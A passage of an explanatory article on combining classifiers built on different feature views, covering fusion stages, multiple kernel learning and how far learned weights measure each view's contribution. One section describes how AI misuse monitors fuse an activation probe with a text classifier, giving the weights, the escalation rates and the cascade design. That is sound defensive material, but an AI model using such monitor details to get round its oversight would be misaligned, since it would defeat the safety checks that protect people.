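# Combining Classifiers Built on Different Kinds of Features, and Whether Each One's Contribution Can Be Measured

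## Views, fusion and the question of credit

A classifier is a program that learns to sort cases into categories from examples labeled with the right answer. Many classifiers use more than one kind of evidence about the same case. For example, a program that predicts a diagnosis can use a patient's scan, blood test and written history. Machine-learning researchers call each kind of evidence a view, and they call the study of training on several views at once multi-view learning. One problem in the field is how to merge the views so that the merged classifier beats the best single-view classifier. Another is how much credit each view deserves for the merged classifier's success. A common way to assign credit is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a team earns among its members. Whether the resulting shares are trustworthy depends on how much the views overlap and on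 what the person asking means by credit.

### What a view is

*A Survey on Multi-view Learning* (Xu, Tao and Xu, 2013) defines a view as a group of variables that describe a case. In the survey, views either come from separate sources, as when a system identifies a person by face, fingerprint, signature and iris, or describe a single source in different ways, such as by the colours and the textures of one photograph. Either way, the views must be matched case by case, so that the fingerprint and the face belong to the same person. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a recent review, gives essentially the same definition: several kinds of data on one set of subjects.

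*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) separates the cues in an image into shape (contours and the arrangement of parts), texture (repetitive patterns and fine surface detail) and colour (regardless of layout). In *Automated flower classification over a large number of classes* (2008), Nilsback and Zisserman built views of this sort for 8,189 photographs of 103 kinds of flower. Their four views recorded colour, the texture and small-scale shape inside the flower, the petals' outer boundary, and their overall layout. Several views are useful because colour distinguishes a bluebell from a sunflower, shape distinguishes a daffodil from a dandelion, and petal pattern distinguishes a pansy from a tiger lily.

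Some monitors, which score an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal states for signs of harm, work in the same way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Anthropic to stop people from tricking a model into helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. One of its views is the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes text. An activation probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers, scores this view. The other view is the text itself, which a separate language model fine-tuned for the job scores. The probe scores every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the text classifier scores the exchange too, and the system adds the two scores with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the text classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about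 5.5% of the traffic to the text classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Google researchers, describes a looser pairing. The probe alone classifies cases where its score is very low or very high, and a prompted language model classifies the rest. The two scores are never combined, so each verdict comes from a single view.

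### Where the views meet

Designers of a multi-view classifier have to choose the stage at which to combine the views. In *Learning Gene Functional Classifications from Multiple Data Types*, Pavlidis, Weston and colleagues (2002) tried all three possible stages on one problem, predicting the function of 2,465 yeast genes from two views. The first view was 79 measurements of how active each gene is under different conditions. The second was 24 numbers recording how closely the gene matches anything found in each of 24 sequenced genomes. They used a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes. It needs only a kernel, a function that scores how similar two cases are, and not the features themselves.

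Early fusion combines the views before training. Pavlidis and colleagues joined each gene's activity measurements and genome matches into one list of 103 numbers and trained a single machine on these lists. For late fusion, they trained one machine on gene activity and another on genome matches, then added the two output scores for each gene. For intermediate fusion, they scored the similarity of each pair of genes separately within each view, added the two similarities, and trained one machine on the sums.

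Early and intermediate fusion both train a single machine, but they differ in which combinations of features it can use. Pavlidis and colleagues used a kernel that raises similarity to the third power, so with early fusion the machine could use products of an activity measurement and a genome match. With intermediate fusion, which adds a separate kernel for each view, it could use only products within one view. The researchers expected relationships within a view to be stronger than those across views, and reasoned that dropping the cross terms would make the machine less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. Intermediate fusion did best, or about as well as the best method, in 21 of the 27 gene classes.

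Gönen and Alpaydın (2011), in *Multiple Kernel Learning Algorithms*, make the same distinctions and classify kernel mixtures as intermediate fusion. In neural networks, intermediate fusion feeds separate layers for each view into shared ones, as Houthuys (2025) explains in *Multi-view mid fusion*. Houthuys also describes the drawbacks of the two extremes: joining the features early ignores the statistical character of each view, while training on the views separately prevents each model from learning from the other views. Some newer methods use a tuning parameter to blend the two approaches.

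The stage at which views are combined also determines how hard it is to measure each one's contribution. Late fusion gives every view a separate score, which shows how much that view added to the final sum. Anthropic's monitor uses late fusion with a gate in front. Early fusion leaves no separate scores, so measuring what the 24 genome features contributed first requires deciding what it means to run the classifier without them.

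### Redundant and complementary views

Two views are redundant when they carry largely the same information about the label, and complementary when each carries information about it that the other lacks. The flower photographs contain both, and they also show that the answer depends on a view's company. The petal boundary alone identified 32.0% of the test flowers, averaged over classes, where blind guessing would manage about 1%. Here is what it added for Nilsback and Zisserman when other views were already present:

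| Other views present | Recognition without the boundary | Recognition with it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Petal layout | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Texture and local shape | 55.1% | 58.6% |
| All three | 71.8% | 72.8% |

The boundary view seems valuable when combined with colour alone, but it adds only one percentage point to the other three views together, because they already provide most of its information about a flower. Colour and texture complement each other far better. Texture alone reached 55.1%, and the two together reached 66.4%.

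*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) contains two toy cases that mark the extremes. In the first, the label equals a numeric feature X1, and a second feature X2 equals X1 plus a little noise. X2 predicts the label very well but adds nothing once X1 is known. In the second, the label is 1 exactly when two independent coin flips differ, so knowing one flip doesn't help predict the label, but knowing both determines it.

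Designers usually want complementary views, and Houthuys cites earlier work in which multi-view learning did best when each view contained information specific to it. Redundant views can also be useful. Xu and colleagues describe a family of methods that train one classifier per view and push the classifiers to agree on unlabelled cases. These methods assume that each view is enough to classify cases on its own.

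For monitors, whether activations add information to the text depends on what the reader of the text can compute. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their classifiers ranked a large set of attempted attacks. The probe and a text classifier agreed less with each other than two text classifiers did, and combining the probe with a text classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone. They took this as a sign that the probe detects complementary signals. Gao (2026) proves in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a frozen model's activations hold no information about the label that its input lacks, which seems to conflict with that reading. The model computes its activations from the input by a fixed rule, so anyone with the full input could in principle recompute them.

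The proof and Anthropic's result can both be right, because the proof assumes a classifier that sees everything the model saw and can extract all the information in it. Anthropic's text classifier is a small language model that misses some of that information, and a probe can supply part of what it misses. So "complementary" can mean that a view holds information found nowhere else, or only that it makes information easier to use. The evidence from Anthropic supports the second, weaker meaning.

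### What "contribution" can mean

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue that "importance" covers several related questions, which they distinguish by the conditions under which a feature has no importance. Three of these questions often come up when people ask how much a view contributed.

One way to measure a view's contribution is to keep the fused model fixed and test how much it relies on that view. In this sense, a view has no importance if changing its values never changes the output. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) introduces a graded version called model reliance. It is the model's average error after one variable's values are switched between cases, divided by its original average error. A result of 2 means that the error doubled, and a result of 1 means that it did not change. Engineers looking for a fault ask about reliance, as do people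 affected by a decision, such as the applicants in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) who want to know why a model decided as it did. Reliance depends on the particular model and its training. Burgert and colleagues found that models for everyday images rely on shape, models for medical images on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images on texture.

One question is what information a view holds about the label, which depends only on the data, not on a particular model. Raskutti and colleagues express it through mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. A view can be informative by itself, $I(X_j;Y)>0$, or can add information to all the others, $I(X_j;Y\mid X_{-j})>0$, where $X_{-j}$ is every view except view $j$. Scientists tend to ask this question. For example, Ewald and colleagues imagine a doctor who has measured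 several biomarkers and wants to know which are associated with a disease at all.

The same doctor may wonder how much would be lost if the laboratory stopped measuring one biomarker. The leave-one-out effect of view $j$ is $R^*_{-j} - R^*$, where $R^*$ is the lowest error achievable with all the views and $R^*_{-j}$ is the lowest achievable by a new model trained without view $j$. This difference matters to whoever pays for the view, such as the operator of a monitor who has to run a second language model on the escalated traffic.

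For an ideal learner, loss often agrees with the information a view adds to the others, but Raskutti and colleagues define loss relative to a chosen class of models and a chosen measure of error. The difference matters for monitors because, by Gao's argument, activations add no information to the full text, yet removing the probe from Anthropic's system would let more attacks through.

A model can rely on a feature that holds no information about the outcome. Ewald and colleagues construct a model that predicts Y as X1 − X2, where X2 is an exact copy of X1 and both are unrelated to Y. The model always outputs zero, and its average squared error is 1. Scrambling X1 but not X2 raises the error to 3, so the model relies on X1, even though a model retrained without it would do just as well. According to *xplainfi* (2026), the paper on an R package for computing importance scores, such scores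 measure how far predictions rely on a feature under a chosen intervention, which is not the same as statistical dependence.

A dispute about image classifiers shows how easily an experiment can confuse a model's reliance on a cue with the information that cue carries. Burgert and colleagues tested convolutional neural networks, a standard design for recognising images, by suppressing one cue at a time. A network with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they shuffled small patches of the image to destroy local shape. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that a drop in accuracy reflects both the network's reliance on a cue and the amount of information about the category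 that the distortion destroyed. They estimated that damage separately, by measuring how much harder the categories became to tell apart in a fixed set of image features, and compared distortions that did similar damage. In this comparison, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurred texture than from warped shape.

The objection is sound, but calibration may not fully explain the reversal. Jiang and colleagues had also replaced the shuffled patches with a smoother warping. At their pilot settings, before they matched the damage, four of the five networks already lost more from the blur.

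### Three scores: A, B and C

Numbers make it easier to keep these questions apart, and three scores are enough. Let Y be the target, the quantity to predict, and let A, B and C be the scores that three views produce. All four have mean 0 and variance 1, so no score looks important merely because of its units. Their correlations are as follows:

| | A | B | C | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 |
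| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

A and B are nearly interchangeable. Each correlates 0.6 with Y, and they correlate 0.9 with each other, so they share 81% of their variance. C is a weaker predictor, but it is independent of A and B, so neither can replace it. In a monitor, A and B might be two text classifiers trained on similar data, and C might be a signal from another source, such as the user's account history.

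The correlations determine how well any weighted sum of the three scores can predict Y. But what a fused model relies on depends on its weights, and two engineers with the same data could reasonably choose different ones.

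## Multiple kernel learning and what its weights show

Multiple kernel learning gives each view its own kernel and learns a weight for each one while training the classifier, so an engineer doesn't have to choose the weights by hand. Researchers often interpret these weights as each view's share of the credit. Whether that interpretation is right depends on how the classifier uses the weights.

### Kernels and the support vector machine

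A kernel, which scores how similar two cases are, can replace the features because it does arithmetic on them implicitly. Suppose that each case is a pair of numbers, $x=(x_1,x_2)$, and that the kernel is the squared dot product:

$$k(x,z)=(x_1z_1+x_2z_2)^2=x_1^2z_1^2+2x_1x_2z_1z_2+x_2^2z_2^2 .$$

The right-hand side is the dot product of two longer lists, $\psi(x)=(x_1^2,\sqrt2\,x_1x_2,x_2^2)$ and $\psi(z)$. A program with this kernel can therefore use the product $x_1x_2$ without computing the longer list. In general, $k(x,z)=\langle\psi(x),\psi(z)\rangle$, where the angle brackets mean a dot product. Another common kernel is $\exp(-d(x,z)/\gamma)$, where $d$ is a distance between the two cases and $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls as $d$ grows.

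A support vector machine scores a case with $f(x)=\langle w,\psi(x)\rangle+b$ and predicts the class from the sign. With labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, training solves

$$\min_{w,b}\; C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\,1-y_if(x_i)\bigr)+\tfrac12\|w\|^2 .$$

The first term penalizes every training case that falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The second keeps the weight vector $w$ short, which widens the gap between the boundary and the nearest cases. The constant $C$ sets the balance between the two terms.

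At the solution, $w$ is a weighted sum of the training cases, $w=\sum_i\alpha_i\psi(x_i)$, so $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_ik(x_i,x)+b$. The number $\alpha_i$ is positive for cases of one class, negative for cases of the other, and zero for cases well clear of the boundary. The cases with nonzero $\alpha_i$ are called support vectors, and the machine classifies a new case by its similarity to them.

### Learning the mixture

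With $M$ views there are $M$ kernels, and multiple kernel learning trains one support vector machine on their mixture

$$k_\theta(x,z)=\sum_{m=1}^M\theta_m k_m(x,z),\qquad \theta_m\ge 0 .$$

The mixing weights $\theta_m$ cannot be negative, which guarantees that the mixture is itself a kernel. The classifier then splits into one function per view:

$$f(x)=b+\sum_m f_m(x),\qquad f_m(x)=\langle w_m,\psi_m(x)\rangle=\theta_m\sum_i\alpha_ik_m(x_i,x).$$

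All the views share the same $\alpha$, because there is only one machine.

Kloft, Brefeld and colleagues (2011), in *ℓp-Norm Multiple Kernel Learning*, trace the field to work of 2004 that learned the mixture and the machine together, at a computing cost too high for practical use. They put the later versions into one problem:

$$\min_{w,b,\theta\ge0}\; C\sum_iV\bigl(f(x_i),y_i\bigr)+\frac12\sum_m\frac{\|w_m\|^2}{\theta_m}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Bigl(\sum_m\theta_m^p\Bigr)^{1/p}\le1 .$$

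Here $V$ is the loss, for example the $\max(0,1-yf)$ of the support vector machine. The penalty divides $\|w_m\|^2$ by $\theta_m$, so a larger mixing weight reduces the penalty on a long weight vector for view $m$. The constraint caps the total mixing weight, because otherwise every $\theta_m$ could grow without limit and the penalty would vanish.

Their simplest algorithm alternates between two steps until the answer stops changing.

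1. Hold $\theta$ fixed and train an ordinary support vector machine on the mixture. This gives $\alpha$, and from it the length of each view's weight vector: $\|w_m\|^2=\theta_m^2q_m$, where $q_m=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_jk_m(x_i,x_j)$.
2. Hold the weight vectors fixed and update the mixing weights with a formula:

$$\theta_m=\frac{\|w_m\|^{2/(p+1)}}{\Bigl(\sum_{m'}\|w_{m'}\|^{2p/(p+1)}\Bigr)^{1/p}} .$$

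A pair of support vectors from the same class adds to $q_m$ in proportion to their similarity under view $m$, and a pair from opposite classes subtracts from it. So $q_m$ is high when the view makes cases of the same class look alike and cases of different classes look different. Kloft and colleagues proved that the alternation reaches the best solution for $p>1$ with the support vector machine's loss. A faster version updates $\theta$ before each machine has finished training, which avoids fully training classifiers on mixtures that will soon be replaced.

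The penalty makes the outcome depend on the units of each view. If someone multiplies all of a view's features by 10, a weight vector a tenth as long does the same job, and the penalty on that view drops. Kloft and colleagues therefore rescale the kernels first. One method divides each kernel by the variance of the data in its own feature space,

$$k(x,z)\;\mapsto\;\frac{k(x,z)}{\frac1n\sum_ik(x_i,x_i)-\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)},$$

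so that every view starts with a variance of 1. Another divides $k(x,z)$ by $\sqrt{k(x,x)\,k(z,z)}$. That gives every case a length of 1, at the price of throwing away whatever the lengths recorded.

### From one view to all of them

The constant $p$ decides how concentrated the mixture is. Putting $\|w_m\|^2=\theta_m^2q_m$ into the update and asking when $\theta$ stops changing gives, for $p>1$,

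$$\theta_m\propto q_m^{1/(p-1)} .$$

Suppose that one view's $q$ is twice another's at the solution. Its mixing weight is then twice as large with $p=2$, eight times as large with $p=4/3$, and only 1.26 times as large with $p=4$. As $p$ approaches 1, the exponent grows without bound, and in the limit only the views with the highest $q$ keep any weight. As $p$ goes to infinity, the exponent falls to zero, every view gets a weight of 1, and the method becomes a support vector machine on the plain sum of the kernels.

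Early work used $p=1$, which tends to give many kernels a weight of zero. Such a sparse mixture looks easier to interpret and avoids computing the dropped kernels for new cases. Kloft and colleagues studied when it also predicts better. One of their tests was predicting where in a cell a protein ends up, a task on which sparse mixtures had already succeeded. It has 69 kernels, most of which compare stretches of the protein's sequence, and four data sets covering different kinds of organism. The error below is 100 times one minus the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between predicted and true labels and is 1 for perfect predictions.

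| $p$ | Plants | Other eukaryotes | Gram-negative bacteria | Gram-positive bacteria | Largest total weight of 16 identical kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.18 | 8.97 | 9.99 | 13.07 | 1 |
| 4/3 | 8.43 | 9.24 | 10.13 | 13.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.47 | 9.43 | 11.01 | 14.68 | 4 |
| 4 | 11.00 | 9.77 | 12.20 | 15.55 | 8 |
| ∞ (plain sum) | 11.85 | 10.33 | 13.33 | 17.63 | 16 |

Each figure is an average over 30 splits of the data, and for the plants the standard errors are about 0.5, so the gap between 8.18 and 11.85 is not chance. The researchers chose $C$ for each split by its score on the test set, which makes the absolute errors somewhat too low, but they did so for every $p$.

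Kloft and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy. The collection contains four sets of 16 kernels. The kernels in a set are computed from the same part of the protein and differ only in where they allow gaps in short substrings. Each classifies about as well alone as the others in its set, so 15 of the 16 add little.

The last column of the table, which follows from the constraint on $\theta$, shows how much total weight such a set can gain from its size. If 16 identical kernels share the whole budget equally, each gets a weight of $16^{-1/p}$, for a total of $16^{1-1/p}$. At $p=1$ the total is 1, the most a single kernel could have. In the plain sum it is 16 times that, so the 64 near-duplicates dominate the other five kernels. The column is an idealisation, because the real kernels are only near-copies and compete for the budget, but the errors rise with its values in all four data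 sets.

The sparse mixture did worse than the plain sum on two other problems from biology. The first was finding where in DNA a gene's transcription starts, using five kernels. The plain sum beat $p=1$ at every training set size, and $p=2$ was the best choice up to 20,000 training cases. At 60,000 cases, every option except $p=1$ did equally well. The second was predicting functional links among 668 yeast enzymes from three kernels. The researchers measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The best single kernel reached 73.4%, the $p=1$ mixture 75.1% and the plain sum 82.9%. The three kernels were all useful and overlapped little, so dropping one didn't help.

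In computer vision, Gehler and Nowozin (2009) compared multiple kernel learning with plain averaging in *On Feature Combination for Multiclass Object Classification*. They used a smaller collection of flower photographs by Nilsback and Zisserman, with 80 pictures of each of 17 kinds of flower. Their seven kernels covered features such as colour, shape and texture. The best single kernel identified 70.6% of the test flowers, an average of all seven identified 84.9%, and multiple kernel learning identified 85.2%. The 0.3-point difference between the two combined scores is not meaningful, because each varied by more than a point across the three splits. Averaging took 10 seconds to tune, train and test, while multiple kernel learning took 97 or 152 seconds, depending on the software.

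Learning the weights did protect against bad views. Gehler and Nowozin made useless kernels out of random numbers and added up to 50 of them to the seven real ones. Accuracy fell sharply for the plain average and for a second simple method that multiplies the kernels together. Multiple kernel learning stayed accurate because its sparse mixture can give a useless kernel zero weight, which an average cannot do.

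On Caltech-101, a standard collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object, the same researchers combined 39 kernels and found multiple kernel learning no better than the simple average. When they combined four kernels built from the same image feature at different scales, the method did worse than the best of the four alone. They concluded that earlier studies might have overestimated multiple kernel learning because those studies had not compared it with the average.

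### Where the method stands now

Image classifiers have since moved to neural networks that learn their own features, and multiple kernel learning is now used mainly where there are few cases and the different kinds of features are already given. Biology is the main example. *Supervised multiple kernel learning approaches for multi-omics data integration* tested it on four public biomedical data sets, with a kernel for each kind of molecular measurement. It did as well as or better than considerably more complex methods, though the paper notes that few people who analyse such data use it. *Bridging scales*, a review of similar work on crop plants, also reports that multiple kernel learning beat various more complex models.

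Neural networks beat ordinary support vector machines on some of these problems. *Transforming multi-omics data into images for disease classification*, another review, describes a study of combined data on gut microbes and metabolism in which a neural network reached an accuracy of 0.843 and a support vector machine reached 0.735. The support vector machine was a baseline without a learned mixture of kernels, so the comparison is weak evidence about multiple kernel learning.

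Researchers are still developing related methods. *Twin Restricted Kernel Machines for Multiview Classification* (2025) proposes a new one and lists eight earlier multi-view versions of the support vector machine. Houthuys tested one that trains a machine for each view and couples them during training. It clearly beat early fusion on data with more features than cases, except when the views were random splits of the features. According to *From Classical Machine Learning to Emerging Foundation Models* (2025), a review of cancer research, methods that push views to agree can suppress the signal carried by only one view when that view is much more informative than the rest.

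The most recent example, *Hybrid Federated Learning for Multimodal Fusion under Missing Modalities and Site Heterogeneity* by Wu, Liang and Shi (2026), presents a version for data that must stay with separate holders, such as hospitals, and in which whole views are missing for some cases. They tested it on recognising what people are doing from body-sensor recordings. The results were modest. At the site where it did worst, the method was not significantly worse than the strongest alternative, and the benefit of penalising whole views varied by data set.

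Wu and colleagues also report a share for each view, the length of its weight vector divided by the sum of all the lengths:

$$\hat\beta_m=\frac{\|w_m\|}{\sum_{m'}\|w_{m'}\|}.$$

This is the update formula above with $p=1$, apart from a small smoothing constant. They write that "the fitted group norms can be interpreted directly as modality weights", where a modality is a view. This is true of the mixture, and elsewhere they say, more carefully, that the shares describe fitted coefficients. But a weight of 0.4 does not mean that the view contributed 40% of the classifier's performance.

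### Reading the weights as importance

Researchers usually interpreted the mixing weights as the influence of each feature on a class. Gehler and Nowozin objected to this based on their flower results. The plain average gave every feature the same weight and was as accurate, so one could argue just as plausibly that all seven features matter equally. Their third method, which learns weights for the scores of separately trained classifiers, gave four of the seven features no weight and reached 85.5%. Three classifiers with practically the same accuracy thus supported three different accounts of which features matter. At most one of those accounts can be true of the flowers, though each may accurately describe its own classifier.

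Even within a single classifier, $\theta_m$ doesn't fully describe a view's contribution. The view's effect on a case is $f_m(x)=\theta_m\sum_i\alpha_ik_m(x_i,x)$, and the sum can be close to zero when $\theta_m$ is large. Kloft and colleagues tested the learned weights on a toy problem where they knew the true pattern. Each case had 50 features, independent within each class, with one kernel per feature. Some features had different averages in the two classes, and the rest were pure noise. The researchers varied the share of noise features, trained classifiers with several values of $p$, and measured the distance between the learned weights and the true pattern after scaling both to length 1.

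With 50 training cases, bad weights accompanied bad predictions. With 800, test errors were low and differed by at most one percentage point across methods, but the weights were still far from the truth. Part of that distance comes from the choice of $p$. A plain sum always gives equal weights, and if only one of the 50 features matters, equal weights are 1.31 from the true pattern, where the maximum distance is 1.41. The classifier can still predict well because, with enough data, the $\alpha$ values make a noise feature's contribution small even if $\theta$ has not, so a good classifier is not evidence of good weights.

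A weight of zero is just as hard to interpret. In the search for gene starts, the $p=1$ mixture concentrated on the best single kernel, which reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.89 by itself. A kernel based on the energy of the DNA's structure reached 0.74 by itself and had little in common with the others, so it looked like a complementary view worth keeping. The $p=1$ mixture dropped it, and the mixtures that kept it predicted better.

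The mixing weights also depend on the scale of each kernel. Dividing a view's weight by 100 and multiplying its kernel by 100 leaves the mixture and every prediction unchanged, but two views that had equal weights would now appear to split the credit about 99 to 1. In practice, a learner trained with the enlarged kernel would rely on it more, because using it would incur a smaller regularisation penalty. Normalising the kernels removes the dependence on units, but the weights then depend on the choice of normalisation. Kloft and colleagues describe two normalisations that treat the data differently, and a set of weights is only meaningful together with the one that produced it.

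### Choosing among redundant views

The problem is clearest when two kernels are identical. The mixture $\theta_1k+\theta_2k$ depends only on $\theta_1+\theta_2$, so at $p=1$ every split of the same total weight between the copies gives the same classifier and the same objective value. For $p>1$ the constraint favours an even split, whatever the data.

Near-copies have a unique answer that is hard to pin down. Take the scores A, B and C, with a kernel for each, and fit them with squared error and a $p=1$ penalty of strength 0.1. At the solution, every view that keeps some weight has a covariance of exactly 0.1 with what remains of Y after the prediction. Covariance is correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so among A, B, C and Y, which all have variance 1, the two are equal. Since A and B correlate 0.9 with each other, the equation for A is

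$$r_{AY}-w_A-0.9\,w_B=0.1,$$

and the one for B is the same with the letters exchanged. For C it is $0.4-w_C=0.1$. With the true correlations of 0.6, A and B receive the same weight. But a training sample never shows exactly the true correlations. Suppose that it shows 0.62 for A and 0.58 for B. If the scores are normally distributed, about one sample of 100 cases in four will have a gap at least that large between them, in one direction or the other.

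| Correlation with Y in the sample | Penalty | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.60, B 0.60 | 0.10 | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| A 0.62, B 0.58 | 0.10 | 56% | 8% | 36% |
| A 0.58, B 0.62 | 0.10 | 8% | 56% | 36% |
| A 0.62, B 0.58 | 0.25 | 71% | 0% | 29% |

The classifiers in the second and third rows make predictions that correlate 0.96, so for most purposes they are the same classifier, but reading the shares as importance would lead to opposite conclusions about A and B. C's share is steady across the first three rows, which suggests that weights are more trustworthy for a view that overlaps with no other. C also has the largest share in the first row, although it is the weakest predictor of the three, because A and B split the weight for the information they have in common. Shapley shares have a related problem with views that are near-copies of each other.

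Bach (2007), in *Consistency of the Group Lasso and Multiple Kernel Learning*, worked out when more data fixes this problem. He studied whether, for the $p=1$ method with squared error and a fixed number of views, the set of views with non-zero weights converges to the correct set as the sample grows. The correct set contains the views with a non-zero part in the best possible sum of one function per view.

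Whether the method finds the right set of views depends on how the irrelevant views correlate with the relevant ones. The condition is simple when each view is a single number and all views face the same penalty. Each irrelevant view is regressed on the relevant ones by ordinary regression, and each coefficient is multiplied by the sign (+1 or −1) of that relevant view's weight in the best predictor of Y. If the sum of these products has an absolute value below 1 for every irrelevant view, the method finds the right set as the sample grows. If the absolute value is above 1 for any of them, no penalty strength makes the method converge to both the right set and the right weights.

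An irrelevant view can therefore overlap strongly with one relevant view and still be dropped. If Y depended on A alone and B were an irrelevant near-copy, the total would be 0.9 and the method would eventually drop B. But if two independent scores are relevant, both with positive weights, and an irrelevant third correlates 0.6 with each, the total is 1.2. The third score correlates more strongly with the sum of the other two than either of them does, so a penalty that favors short lists keeps selecting it, however many cases there are.

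Bach checked the condition by simulation. He drew 10,000 random problems with four views, two of them relevant, and fitted each to 1,000 cases. When the quantity was below 1, the method nearly always found the right views and estimated their weights well. Failures became steadily more common as it rose past 1. The theory also assumes that no view can be rebuilt from the others, so it doesn't cover exact duplicates. For data from several sources, Bach describes this assumption as a requirement that they be "heterogeneous enough".

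He also found a fix. It first fits all the views together with a penalty that does not push any of them to zero. It then runs multiple kernel learning with a separate penalty for each view, heavy for those that were small in the first fit and light for those that were large. This recovers the right set in the limit without any condition on the overlap. The first fit adds another constant to tune. If this constant is too large, all the views face the same penalty again, and if it is too small, the first fit picks up noise. The theorem guarantees only the correct list of views, not that the sizes of the weights measure how much each one contributes.

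### A large weight on a view without signal

A view on the correct list may still hold no information about the label by itself. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) is written for researchers who train classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of where the brain processes something. In its first example, channel 1 records the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the disturbance. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal perfectly, so the best classifier gives the two channels weights of equal size, although channel 2 contains no information about the signal.

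In their second example the useless-looking channel gets the larger weight. The two classes differ in their average on channel 1, at $+1.5$ and $-1.5$, and have the same average on channel 2. Within each class the channels vary together, with covariance matrix

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.02&-0.30\\-0.30&0.15\end{pmatrix}.$$

The best linear classifier has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$ times the difference between the class averages, which gives 1 for channel 1 and 2 for channel 2. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for channel 1 alone, 0.04 for channel 2 alone, and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

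Haufe and colleagues discuss weights on raw channels, not mixing weights, but the same effect can occur in multiple kernel learning. The constraint $\theta_m\ge0$ applies only to the kernels' weights, so the function that a view contributes can still have either sign. Part of the excess weight on channel 2 comes from units, since that channel varies much less than channel 1. After both channels are rescaled to a variance of 1, as kernel normalisation would do, the magnitudes of the two weights are in a ratio of about 70 to 30. A view with no signal of its own would therefore still get a share of about 30%.

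That share correctly reflects the classifier's use of channel 2, since dropping the channel would lower the correlation from 0.92 back to 0.83. In the terms Raskutti and colleagues use, the channel has no information about the label by itself but adds information to the other channel. It is an error to conclude that a view carries the signal because the classifier uses it, and the error would be serious for the surgeon whom Haufe and colleagues imagine deciding where to cut.

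Their remedy is to compute a second set of numbers from the weights, which they call an activation pattern. For a classifier with one output, the pattern amounts to the covariance between each channel and that output. In the second example, it is proportional to 1 for channel 1 and 0 for channel 2, as it should be. The method has become popular among brain researchers. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses it for the reason Haufe and colleagues gave, that a classifier can give weight to sources with no relevant signal in order to cancel noise elsewhere.

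But the pattern has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't show which inputs the classifier uses. In the last row of the table above, the classifier is $0.37A+0.15C$ and ignores B. The covariance of its output with B is still $0.9\times0.37=0.33$, more than twice the figure for C, which the classifier does use, because B resembles A. That high score is correct for a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry the signal. An engineer who wants to know what would happen if B broke down should look instead at the mixing weight, which is zero, though only for the classifier that this particular sample and penalty produced.

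## Late fusion of separate classifiers

Late fusion combines only the scores of separate classifiers, whereas multiple kernel learning trains one classifier on all the views. With late fusion, an engineer can therefore test each classifier alone, replace one without retraining the others, and combine different types of model, for example a neural network for a scan with a simple regression for a blood test.

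Late fusion misses any pattern that exists only in the views jointly. In the example from Ewald and colleagues, the label is 1 exactly when two coin flips differ. A classifier given only one flip can only score every case at 50%, and no rule can recover the label from two constant scores. The disturbance channel in the example from Haufe and colleagues would also drop out. It holds no information about the label, so a classifier for that channel alone outputs a constant, which leaves nothing to subtract from channel 1. Late fusion would therefore measure no contribution from the flips or the disturbance channel, although early fusion could make full use of them.

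### From separate scores to one decision

Late fusion has four steps:

1. Train one classifier on each view, with the same labels.
2. Put the scores on a common scale.
3. Combine the scores for each case into one number.
4. Choose a threshold above which the system predicts "positive".

The second step, putting the scores on a common scale, is easy to overlook. A support vector machine outputs a number without fixed limits, while a logistic regression outputs a probability. If one view's scores run from −10 to 10 and another's from −1 to 1, adding them will let the first determine the result in nearly every case. A common remedy is to convert each score into a probability by fitting an S-shaped curve, ideally on cases outside the classifier's training set.

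A cruder remedy is to rescale every score to the same variance. Van Loon, Fokkema and colleagues (2020) point out in *View selection in multi-view stacking* that this loses information when the scores are already probabilities. A classifier that learned little from its features gives probabilities bunched around the average, and stretching them makes small fluctuations look like confident predictions.

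The threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. In *On Combining Classifiers*, Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) checked people's claimed identities using a frontal photograph, a profile and a voice recording. They reported each system's error at the threshold where the proportion of genuine people it rejected equaled the proportion of impostors it accepted.

### Fixed rules and independence

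The simplest way to combine scores is to average them. Another is to multiply the probabilities. A third adds up log-likelihood ratios, and for this one Bayes' theorem supplies a justification:

$$\log\frac{P(1\mid x_1,\dots,x_M)}{P(0\mid x_1,\dots,x_M)}=\log\frac{P(1)}{P(0)}+\sum_{m=1}^M\log\frac{p(x_m\mid 1)}{p(x_m\mid 0)} .$$

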